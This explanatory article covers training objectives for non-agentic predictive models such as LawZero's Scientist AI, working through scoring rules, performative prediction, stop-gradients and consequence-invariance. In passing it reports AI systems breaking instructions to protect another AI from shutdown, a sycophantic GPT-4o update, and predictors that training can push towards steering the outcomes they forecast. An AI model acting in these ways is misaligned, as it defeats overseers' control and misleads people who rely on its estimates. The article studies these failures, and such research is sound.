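# Training objectives proposed for trustworthy non-agentic predictive models

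## What is a non-agentic predictor, and what does its training objective decide?

A non-agentic predictor is an AI model that answers a question with a probability and has no goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the model receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05, its estimate of the chance that the statement is true. LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. Its design, Scientist AI, is the most developed proposal for such a model.

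Weather services have used software to forecast probabilities for decades, and nobody regards that software as an agent. LawZero's proposal is more demanding because its predictor would estimate the probability of any true-or-false statement that natural language can express, including statements about people, other AI systems and the effects of releasing its own answers. Its advocates want to use it to weigh scientific hypotheses and as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Both uses require estimates that are not biased towards a preferred outcome.

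Whether a predictor's outputs lean toward influencing events depends largely on its training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. A forecaster who can influence an event can score well either by learning how it will go or by making it go as forecast. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game. A model that only outputs numbers has less influence than a player, but it still has some because people act on forecasts. The central question about any proposed objective is therefore whether it ever rewards the predictor for changing the events it predicts.

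### Agency as a matter of degree

LawZero's researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. This division goes back to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which built on frameworks by Krueger and Tegmark.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from knowledge. Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. Fornasiere and colleagues describe it as a broken symmetry, in which an agent favours one of two possible states of the world that are otherwise equivalent. A chess engine is goal-directed because it is built to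 win and could as easily have been built to lose. In their view, a classifier that learns only to fit its observations is not goal-directed.

Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence and give up as much of the other two properties as possible. The two accounts differ on how much this improves safety. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one reduces the risks substantially, which is easier to defend when each property comes in degrees.

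Limiting the predictor's affordances provides only weak protection on its own. The 2025 proposal gives the example of an election forecast that influences the election. It also describes how a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the answer, which would make a harmless predictor part of an agent. Much of the safety case for the predictor itself therefore depends on the absence of goal-directedness, the property that a training objective can instil or leave out.

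### How training shapes a probability

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A loss is a number that measures how bad one of its outputs was. If the predictor gives rain a probability of 0.05, the loss should be small if the day is dry and large if it rains. A gradient update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and training a large model consists of a great many such updates. For example, a toy predictor might have only one parameter, the log-odds of rain, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the reported probability. If *q* is 0.05 and the step size is 0.1, one observed rainy day moves *q* to about 0.055.

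Two losses are common in work on forecasting. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the reported probability of rain is 0.05, the Brier score is 0.0025 on a dry day and 0.9025 on a wet one. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same report gives a loss of about 0.05 on a dry day and 3.0 on a wet one. The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. If it rains after a report of 0.0001, the Brier score is just under its maximum of 1, while log loss is 9.2 and has no maximum.

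Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the forecaster reports its real probability. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.05. A predictor that reports 0.05 has an expected log loss of

0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.20,

and one that reports 0.20 has an expected log loss of about 0.29. Exaggeration costs something, and so does understatement. The guarantee carries a condition, though: the report must not affect the outcome. Nobody makes it rain by forecasting rain, but a forecast of a bank run is another matter.

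Small changes to a loss can change the best answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier has a preference if its designers artificially put double weight on one class. If the log loss counts double whenever it rains, the report with the lowest expected loss moves from 0.05 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.095. The predictor then overstates the chance of rain, but it has no incentive to cause rain, because its reports don't affect the weather. Rewarding a predictor for influencing outcomes is a separate fault, and a more dangerous one when people act on its answers.

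Scores of this kind need observed outcomes, which many important questions never have. Nobody directly observes another person's intentions, for example. Bayesian inference offers a target for such cases. It uses data to update a prior, the probabilities of competing hypotheses before seeing the data, to a posterior, their probabilities afterwards. Suppose that rain falls in Montreal on either 5% or 20% of New Year's Days, that the two hypotheses have equal prior probability, and that the last ten New Year's Days were all dry. The probability of ten dry days is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, under the first hypothesis and 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, under the second. Multiplying each by its prior probability of one half and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives posterior probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.15.

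Which of the two hypotheses holds is a latent variable: nobody observes it directly, but it helps to explain what people do observe. To forecast, one averages over it:

*P*(rain) = 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20 ≈ 0.07.

This is the law of total probability. A predictor that breaks it gives answers that depend on how the questioner splits up the question, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out in examining whether current language models obey the law. The averaging also guards against overconfidence. A method that kept only the better hypothesis would report 0.05 and discard the 15% chance that rain is four times as common. For a guardrail, the discarded hypothesis might be the one under which an action is lethal, and the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues gives this as a main reason for preferring the Bayesian target. Their prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, and the penalty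 grows exponentially with length.

A pocket calculator can compute the sum over two hypotheses, but nobody can compute it over every theory that language can express, so a neural network has to approximate the result.

### The case against imitation and approval

Pretraining, the first stage of training for today's large language models, already uses log loss. It scores the probabilities that the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this as reducing a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the text. LawZero objects that these probabilities are about what people write rather than what is true. Given the opening of a sentence about Montreal's weather, a pretrained model estimates how a writer would continue it. The model divides probability among "rain", "showers"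 and "a wet start" even though they describe the same event, and it gives a popular mistake a high probability because many people wrote it down.

A further objection, which Bengio makes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026, is that people wrote the training text in pursuit of goals, so a model that reproduces its patterns picks up those goals too. As evidence, he and others cite peer preservation, in which AI systems break instructions to protect another AI from shutdown. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that this is hard to explain as a by-product of reward-seeking, since a system gains little by protecting another, whereas protecting one's own kind is very human. *AI Safety* (2026) repeats the argument but says only that imitation "could explain" some of the misbehaviour, and the evidence doesn't support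 much more than that. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought that the explicit goals developers now train into agents were the more obvious danger, and Bengio answered that he worries about both.

This is in some tension with the three-part account, under which a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Fornasiere and colleagues address this by distinguishing the model from its use. The model has no preferences as a description of its corpus. But sentences sampled from it often behave like an agent's, especially when the context sets up a goal, because the people it imitates are agents. A predictor of truth rather than text would not need to be sampled this way, and LawZero hopes to build one partly by labelling most of the training data as records of who said what.

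The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a high reward. Part of this stage rewards answers that human raters approve of, or that a model trained to predict those raters would score highly. The objection applies more directly here, because the reward depends on the answer's effect on somebody. For example, a rater planning an outdoor party for New Year's Day might mark "it will almost certainly stay dry" above "there is a 5% chance of rain". The update would then shift the model towards reassurance, whatever the weather records show. A rater with the records at hand might well prefer the accurate answer, but approval favours flattery where raters cannot check, which is often the case for the questions on which people most want help.

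Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively agreeable. In its review, OpenAI said that an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the formal paper on Scientist AI, that such flattery can harm psychologically vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans.

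The usual recipe may still be fixable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' patches will fail. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, so other approaches are worth trying.

### From oracle AI to Scientist AI

The idea of an AI that only answers questions predates today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Work in that tradition largely assumed a superintelligent system and looked for ways to contain it. The Scientist AI proposal is instead to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

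The February 2025 proposal described this without equations. It combined a world model that generates causal theories to explain observations with an inference machine that uses those theories to assign probabilities to answers. Bengio and colleagues planned first to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, and later to train a new system from scratch on a Bayesian objective. They acknowledged that researchers had so far tried the relevant inference methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate, and that no one had yet shown that the methods could be scaled up.

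Bengio launched LawZero on June 3, 2025. In its founding statement, LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of more than 15 researchers and listed donors including the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. It chose a nonprofit structure to protect its work from market and government pressure.

The formal paper followed in June 2026 and changed the design somewhat. A Predictor returns the probability of a statement in a given context. It can answer directly or average over latent statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. These statements can change the Predictor's answer, much as a proof sketch can raise or lower one's confidence in a conjecture. Ordinary program code surrounds both components and can withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm. The paper requires a training objective whose unique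 optimum is the Bayesian posterior, and it forbids any training signal that depends on the consequences of deploying a prediction. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Their argument does not cover misuse by people or mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

The proposal sets out requirements but not a complete method for meeting them. The paper gives no completed algorithm for preparing the data, for example, and LawZero is still developing the system. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September that the two governments had committed C$300 million to the next phase of the work.

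Because the paper says what an objective must achieve without supplying a finished one, the candidates have to come from a wider literature, much of it written for other purposes. They fall into six families:

- Truthfulness rewards give a higher score to answers that a judge or a reference source marks as true.
- Forecasting scores, log loss and the Brier score among them, grade probabilities against events once the outcome is known.
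- Amortized Bayesian inference trains a network once, so that it returns approximate posterior probabilities for new questions without a fresh computation each time.
- Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build explanations step by step and sample each one with probability proportional to a positive reward.
- Latent-variable training of chain of thought treats the written reasoning between question and answer as unobserved, and favours reasoning that makes the known answer more probable.
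- Latent-variable world models infer which facts about the world would best explain both the measurements and the things people have said.

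## When does a training signal reward a predictor for influencing outcomes?

A performative prediction is one whose release changes the probability of the event predicted. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" performs an action rather than describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of credit scoring, which can lead customers to rearrange their finances to suit the model. Such influence is sometimes welcome, as when a good collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crash it predicts, an example from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The fault to look for in a training objective is therefore a reward for influence, rather than influence alone. Such a reward is any part of training that favours a predictor because of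 what its published answers cause.

A model can predict the consequences of its answers without being rewarded for influencing outcomes. LawZero describes a user who asks whether a series of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The surrounding code then queries it for the probability of harm if the user received that figure, gets an estimate of 30%, and withholds the answer. The model has predicted the effects of its own output, but the exchange does not change its parameters.

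Training scores a predictor on consequences when it grades an answer against an outcome that occurred after the answer was released and may have depended on it. Training selects for consequences when it also shifts the model towards answers that scored well because of their effects. Training can score a predictor on consequences without selecting for them.

### A forecast that affects its own accuracy

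Suppose that a website publishes the probability *p* that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so the campaign succeeds with probability

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

A forecast of 0 leaves the campaign with a 20% chance, and a forecast of 1 raises its chance to 80%. The only forecast that is still right after publication is 0.5, the solution to *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The technical literature calls this self-consistent forecast a fixed point.

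If the website grades its model with the Brier score, the expected loss is

*L*(*p*) = *f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

This comes to 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and to 0.20 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The curve has its peak at 0.5, so the honest forecast scores worse than every other forecast the model could publish. Rewriting the loss shows why:

*L*(*p*) = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

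The squared term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The product *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when the event has a 50% chance.

| Published forecast | True chance of success | Cost of inaccuracy | Cost of unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
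| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 0 is wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, but it also makes the campaign's failure easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.09. A learner rewarded for realised accuracy therefore moves its forecast towards 0 or 1, and the campaign's chance of success shifts in the same direction. Log loss does not solve the problem. Its unlimited penalty for confident mistakes rules out forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, but the forecasts that minimise expected log loss in this example are about 0.17 and 0.83. When the website publishes 0.17, the campaign succeeds about 30% of the time.

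The example belongs to a family that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In that family *f*(*p*) = *c* + *α*(*p* − *c*), where *c* is the self-consistent forecast (here 0.5) and *α* is the strength of the influence (here 0.6). They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one without ties for the best report) and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some pattern of influence makes a different forecast score better, even if the world dampens the effect of forecasts. If a smooth pattern of influence is chosen at random, then under mild conditions there is zero probability that a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

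The error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For two outcomes and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most *α*/2, so a forecaster who can move the probability by at most ten percentage points would misreport it by at most five. They also simulated 948 random linear patterns of influence over five outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities. These are toy models, so the figures are only a rough guide to real forecasting, but they suggest that an influential forecaster could be noticeably wrong and still score better than an honest one.

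### Treating the outcome as a fixed label

Ordinary gradient training would not follow this incentive. Suppose that the model publishes *p*, the campaign ends, and the developers record the result *y* as 1 or 0. The gradient of the Brier score with respect to *p* is then 2(*p* − *y*). This calculation treats *y* as a fixed number in a file. It contains no term for the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different result. On average over outcomes, the gradient is

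2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) = 0.8(*p* − 0.5).

The gradient is positive above 0.5 and negative below it, so gradient descent converges to the honest forecast of 0.5 from either side. With a step size of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 reaches about 0.67 after ten updates and 0.51 after fifty.

Differentiating the expected loss itself gives a different answer, because *f*(*p*) now changes along with *p*:

*L*′(*p*) = 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + 0.6(1 − 2*p*) = 0.2 − 0.4*p*.

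The extra term, 0.6(1 − 2*p*), is the reward for influence. It is the strength of the influence multiplied by the change in loss from making success more likely. Here it has the opposite sign to the honest term and is 1.5 times as large. A model that starts at 0.51 moves away from 0.5 and reaches 1 after about a hundred updates of the same step size.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove the general version. An update that holds the outcome fixed has zero gradient at a self-consistent forecast, and it converges there from nearby if the slope of *f* is below 1 at that point and the steps are small enough. They warn that other common methods bring the extra term back. Policy-gradient methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, can learn by trial and error to make extreme forecasts, because these score better, without any formula for *f*.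 Q-learning estimates the score that each answer tends to get and favours the highest, with the same result. The loss function alone therefore does not determine whether an objective rewards influence. Two developers could use the same campaigns and the same Brier score, and one could get a forecaster that reports 0.5 while the other gets one that reports 0 or 1.

Holding the outcome fixed removes the reward for influence, but the forecasts still affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which has three self-consistent values, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Fixed-label updates settle at 0.1 if they start below 0.6 and at 0.9 if they start above it. Training doesn't reward either result over the other, but the starting point determines whether a bank run is unlikely or very likely. Maximising realised accuracy would favour 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.6,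 because an honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.09 at either of those values and 0.24 at 0.6.

Some situations have no self-consistent forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example about Covid-19. If the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. Otherwise they don't impose it and many cases occur, so every published probability is wrong. The paper proposes forecasting separately for each policy.

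### Selection outside the gradient

A finished model's parameters depend both on the gradient and on which models developers keep or discard after comparing them. These choices can reward influence even when the gradient does not. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* from one that would not. In the crowdfunding example, an incentive to publish extreme forecasts is present for every learner, but it is hidden from one that treats outcomes as fixed labels.

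In their simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction of each is 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. Gradient descent on the current loss accounts only for the immediate increase in error, and learners trained with it alone passed the test by keeping their predictions near 0.

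Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. A learner that has strayed above 0.5 can have a lower loss at the end of an interval, because the benefit has arrived by then. Adding population-based training could produce high failure rates even though the loss function hadn't changed. Treutlein and Hudson warn similarly about hyperparameter search, in which developers try many training settings and keep those with the best accumulated score. Retraining on outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced raises related concerns.

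### The rule in the Scientist AI paper

In the formal paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues turn the distinction between predicting consequences and selecting for them into a rule. Under Requirement 3.36, the objective, the update rule and the choice between checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) must not contain any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the realised, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. Realised consequences are those observed after release, such as the success of a campaign. Predicted consequences come from a forecast of what the release would do, and desired consequences come from the preferences of the people who run the training.

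The rule also forbids developers to train the Predictor away from answers that it predicts will cause harm, because that would select answers by their effects, even if the intention is good. Ordinary safety training that penalises harmful answers could therefore break the rule. The paper leaves harm prevention to the guardrail, whose criteria are explicit and can be audited.

The rule does allow the Predictor to learn what its answers would cause. Requirement 3.28 treats a deployed prediction, one released to somebody who may act on it, as an intervention, meaning a value set from outside. In the crowdfunding example, the Predictor should be able to estimate the chance of success if the website publishes 0.3. The correct estimate is 0.38, and every other published value also has a definite correct estimate. The surrounding code can then look for a value that remains correct after its own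 release, which is 0.5, and publish it. If several values qualify, as in the bank example, the code must choose between them by explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. People can then inspect a choice that would otherwise depend on the starting point of training. If no value qualifies, the code can publish the one that comes closest.

Scientist AI also differs from the fixed-label update in where its labels come from. The update ignores the effect of forecasts on outcomes, but the outcomes it uses as labels still respond to the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset before a training run, so nothing the Predictor causes during or after the run can enter that dataset. Developers may add the observed consequences to a larger dataset for a later run.

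### Invariance under relabelled futures

A ban on explicit signals might still leave an implicit one, so Bengio and colleagues add a formal symmetry condition. Swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand should not change how a disinterested training process works. For example, a fair coin will be tossed after training. If swapping heads and tails throughout the description of the future changes the value an objective gives a predictor, the objective favours one side of the coin.

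The definition starts from a relabelling *σ* of all possible worlds. It must be reversible, leave the past as it was and preserve the prior probability of every event. Applied to a statement, *σ* might turn "the coin lands heads" into "the coin lands tails". Applied to a predictor *Q*, it gives *σQ*, which answers each question as *Q* would answer the relabelled question. The condition then applies at three levels:

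- A predictor is consequence-invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*) for every such relabelling and every question *y* in context *x* for which the relabelled question is also one the predictor can answer.
- An objective is consequence-invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(*σQ*).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to move from *σQ* to *σQ*′ as from *Q* to *Q*′.

Under Requirement 5.4, the objective and the training process must be invariant, but the predictor need not be invariant at every step, because a half-trained network makes lopsided mistakes and would almost certainly fail such a test.

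The Bayesian posterior itself does satisfy the condition, and the proof is short. Write *P*₀ for the prior and *D* for the dataset. Then

*P*₀(*σy* | *σx*, *D*) = *P*₀(*σy*, *σx*, *σD*) / *P*₀(*σx*, *σD*) = *P*₀(*y*, *x*, *D*) / *P*₀(*x*, *D*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

The dataset lies in the past, so *σD* equals *D*, which gives the first equality. The relabelling preserves the prior, which gives the second. Bayesian updating changes the probability of a future only through the evidence, so swapping futures that have the same prior probability and fit the evidence equally well doesn't change their probabilities. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is also invariant, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy.

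Bengio and colleagues also argue that an objective with an explicit preference between consequences cannot satisfy invariance. Suppose that two predictors are equally accurate, and that *J* ranks one above the other only because deploying it makes event *A* more likely than event *B*, which has the same prior probability. Swapping *A* and *B* should reverse the ranking. But under invariance, the swap leaves both values of *J* unchanged, so the ranking cannot reverse. They present this as an argument about a typical kind of violation, not as a theorem, and leave the exact relation between the informal rule and the formal condition to future work.

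The paper describes the condition as strong and hard to certify from a system's behaviour, because demonstrating a violation requires finding a symmetry that moves the relevant events. It suggests that developers could instead construct an objective that satisfies the condition by definition. At present, the condition is more useful as a design target than as a test for outside auditors.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

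The paper's main illustration is a random walk on a number line. A marker moves one place to the right or left at each step, and a predictor publishes the probability that the marker will move right. Any published probability between ¼ and ¾ becomes the actual probability, so if the forecast is 0.7, the marker moves right with probability 0.7.

Any forecast within this range would be accurate. A predictor could therefore publish 0.75 whenever the marker is left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it is right of +10. This would hold the marker near +10, and the stated probabilities would match the observed frequencies exactly. The fixed-label update would not correct this behaviour, because its average gradient is zero at every forecast in the range.

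Consequence-invariance does impose a restriction. Reflecting the line exchanges right and left, and this preserves the prior if every possible deployed forecast is equally likely beforehand. An invariant predictor must therefore give a move to the right from position *z* the same probability as a move to the left from −*z*. If *b*(*z*) is the amount by which its forecast of a move to the right exceeds ½, then

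*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), and so *b*(0) = 0.

The rule that holds the marker near +10 violates this condition because *b* is +0.25 at both −5 and +5, so no invariant predictor can follow it.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. A predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0 satisfies the condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. By the same algebra, a predictor could also satisfy it by driving the marker to +10 from the right half of the line and to −10 from the left half. It would treat the two sides alike but still control how far the marker ends up from the centre.

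The strength of the protection also depends on how many symmetries map an event to alternatives that do not overlap with it and that the Predictor's limited query language can express. The paper calls this a critical caveat but does not analyse it. Suppose, for example, that thousands of small accidents decide an election. Many rearrangements of those accidents preserve the prior, but they may map "the incumbent wins" to a combination of accidents too complex to describe in a statement of reasonable length. The formal condition would then do little to prevent a preference for the incumbent.

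A companion example with more symmetry gives a stronger result. The marker moves around a circle, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position. Because every starting position is equally likely, an invariant predictor cannot steer the marker towards any particular place. Most real events probably have less symmetry.

The result for the number line also depends on the prior over deployed forecasts, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. If the prior assigned probability 1 to the deployment of one particular self-consistent steering rule, the posterior would reproduce that rule, and the definition would count it as invariant. Neutral training cannot correct a non-neutral prior, so the authors treat the prior's neutrality as a separate assumption.

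### Keeping losses about the future away from beliefs about the past

Bengio and colleagues sketch one objective that would obey Requirement 3.36:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past stands for predictions about the dataset, the events that led to it and the mechanisms that explain it. Q_future stands for predictions about later events, including the effects of deployment. The symbol sg stands for a stop-gradient, which leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. The fixed-label update in the crowdfunding example is equivalent to a stop-gradient on *f*(*p*).

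Suppose a model has records of many earlier campaigns. J_past would use them to fit beliefs about how strongly backers respond to published odds, and J_future would train the forecast for a new campaign to agree with those beliefs. The stop-gradient prevents J_future from directly changing the beliefs. Without it, training could also lower J_future by changing them, for example to ones under which the new campaign is easier to predict. The construction relies on past and future events sharing the same mechanisms (Requirement 3.32), since otherwise the behaviour of earlier backers would not help predict that of later ones.

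The paper describes this split as sufficient for the informal rule, but does not yet analyse whether it satisfies the formal condition, Requirement 5.4. A practical difficulty also arises if one network makes both kinds of prediction with the same parameters. The stop-gradient blocks the direct route from J_future to the beliefs, but an update that improves the forecasts also changes the shared parameters, which may change the beliefs. It is unclear whether such changes would favour any particular consequences. Training could also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, which the paper addresses with a separate safety theorem.

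### A checklist for training objectives

The distinction between scoring and selection leads to three questions about any proposed method.

1. **Where do the labels come from?** They may be records that existed before training, events that happen later, ratings by people, or estimates by another model. Records that predate a predictor cannot respond to it, although they may reflect the influence of earlier ones.
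2. **Can the output affect the labels?** Every score depends on the answer, so the question is whether the thing that the answer is compared with depends on it too. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes such a case formally as one in which the probability of the outcome depends on both the features of the case and the prediction given for it. In principle, one can check by holding the case fixed, varying the prediction and observing whether the outcome changes.
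3. **Does the gradient or the selection depend on that effect?** The answer has to cover everything that decides which parameters survive, including searches over training settings and the choice between checkpoints.

A training objective rewards a predictor for influencing outcomes if the predictor's outputs can affect the labels and some part of training depends on that effect. Training with log loss on old weather records doesn't reward influence, because the model's forecasts cannot change the records. Training on human approval does, because the model's answers affect the ratings.

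## Does rewarding true answers produce an honest predictor?

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the system believes. Owain Evans and colleagues drew this distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021), and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes it precise. Suppose a system is asked for the value of a variable *Y* and answers "*y*". The answer is truthful if *Y* equals *y*. It is honest if, given what the system has observed, its own model of the world assigns no other value a higher probability than *y*. The paper's example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats their call, he is honest but not truthful. For a neural network, "belief" here means only the probabilities in its internal model, so the definition doesn't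 require the network to have a mind.

Unlike Friedl and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues define honesty in terms of probabilities in the Scientist AI paper. Their Predictor is honest if its probabilities are a calibrated, fair and non-strategic approximation of the Bayesian posterior. Calibrated means that when it gives statements a probability of 5%, about 5% of them turn out to be true. The difference matters for a guardrail. If an action has a 5% chance of killing somebody, the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition is "it won't", because that is the more probable outcome. The Predictor should return 0.05, which may well be enough to block the action.

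Developers cannot reliably read a network's beliefs, so they cannot directly reward either kind of honesty, but they can often check whether an answer is true. Friedl and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for every true answer maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most probable. Similarly, a referee who knows that an infallible video review will check all his calls should call what he believes. Rewarding true answers therefore gives the system an incentive to be honest, provided that the check is sound.

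### Credit for admitting ignorance

If a reward counts only correct answers, a model should always guess, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never is. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use a reward with three values: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model whose best answer has probability *p* of being right expects a reward of

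*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

from giving it, so it should answer if *p* is above one half and otherwise abstain. More generally, if abstaining earns *r*, the model should answer when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2.

The training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If both receive a reward of −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If the abstention receives 0 instead, training shifts the model towards abstaining. In groups that also contained a correct answer, the share of abstentions fell during training, as it should.

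The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, and CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answered with the help of retrieved documents. Before training, it got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. After training, the results depended on the reward for abstaining much as the formula predicts:

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if *p* is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
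|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the best truthfulness score, which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score also gives abstentions no credit, so it suits this reward. If an abstention counted as half a correct answer, the model in the last row would score best, at 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which developers have to decide for each use.

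The trained model seems to have learned something about the limits of its knowledge. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the model that earned −1 for abstaining was wrong almost every time. Without retrieved documents, though, training reduced the share of correct answers from 40.1% to 38.7%, so the whole improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions.

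Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding honesty more directly. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, treated the question as unknown to the model if all 256 were wrong, and gave +1 for "I don't know" on those questions. Adding this to the three-valued reward lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7. They say the score fell because the model's knowledge changed during training, after they had compiled the list of unknown questions.

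Under this kind of reward, whether the model answers or abstains shows only whether its confidence was above or below the designers' threshold. This limits the reward's usefulness for training a predictor, because a guardrail needs the confidence value itself.

### A reward for stating the right confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with a confidence *q*, its stated probability that the answer is right. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

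*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove this and extend the result to other bounded proper scoring rules.

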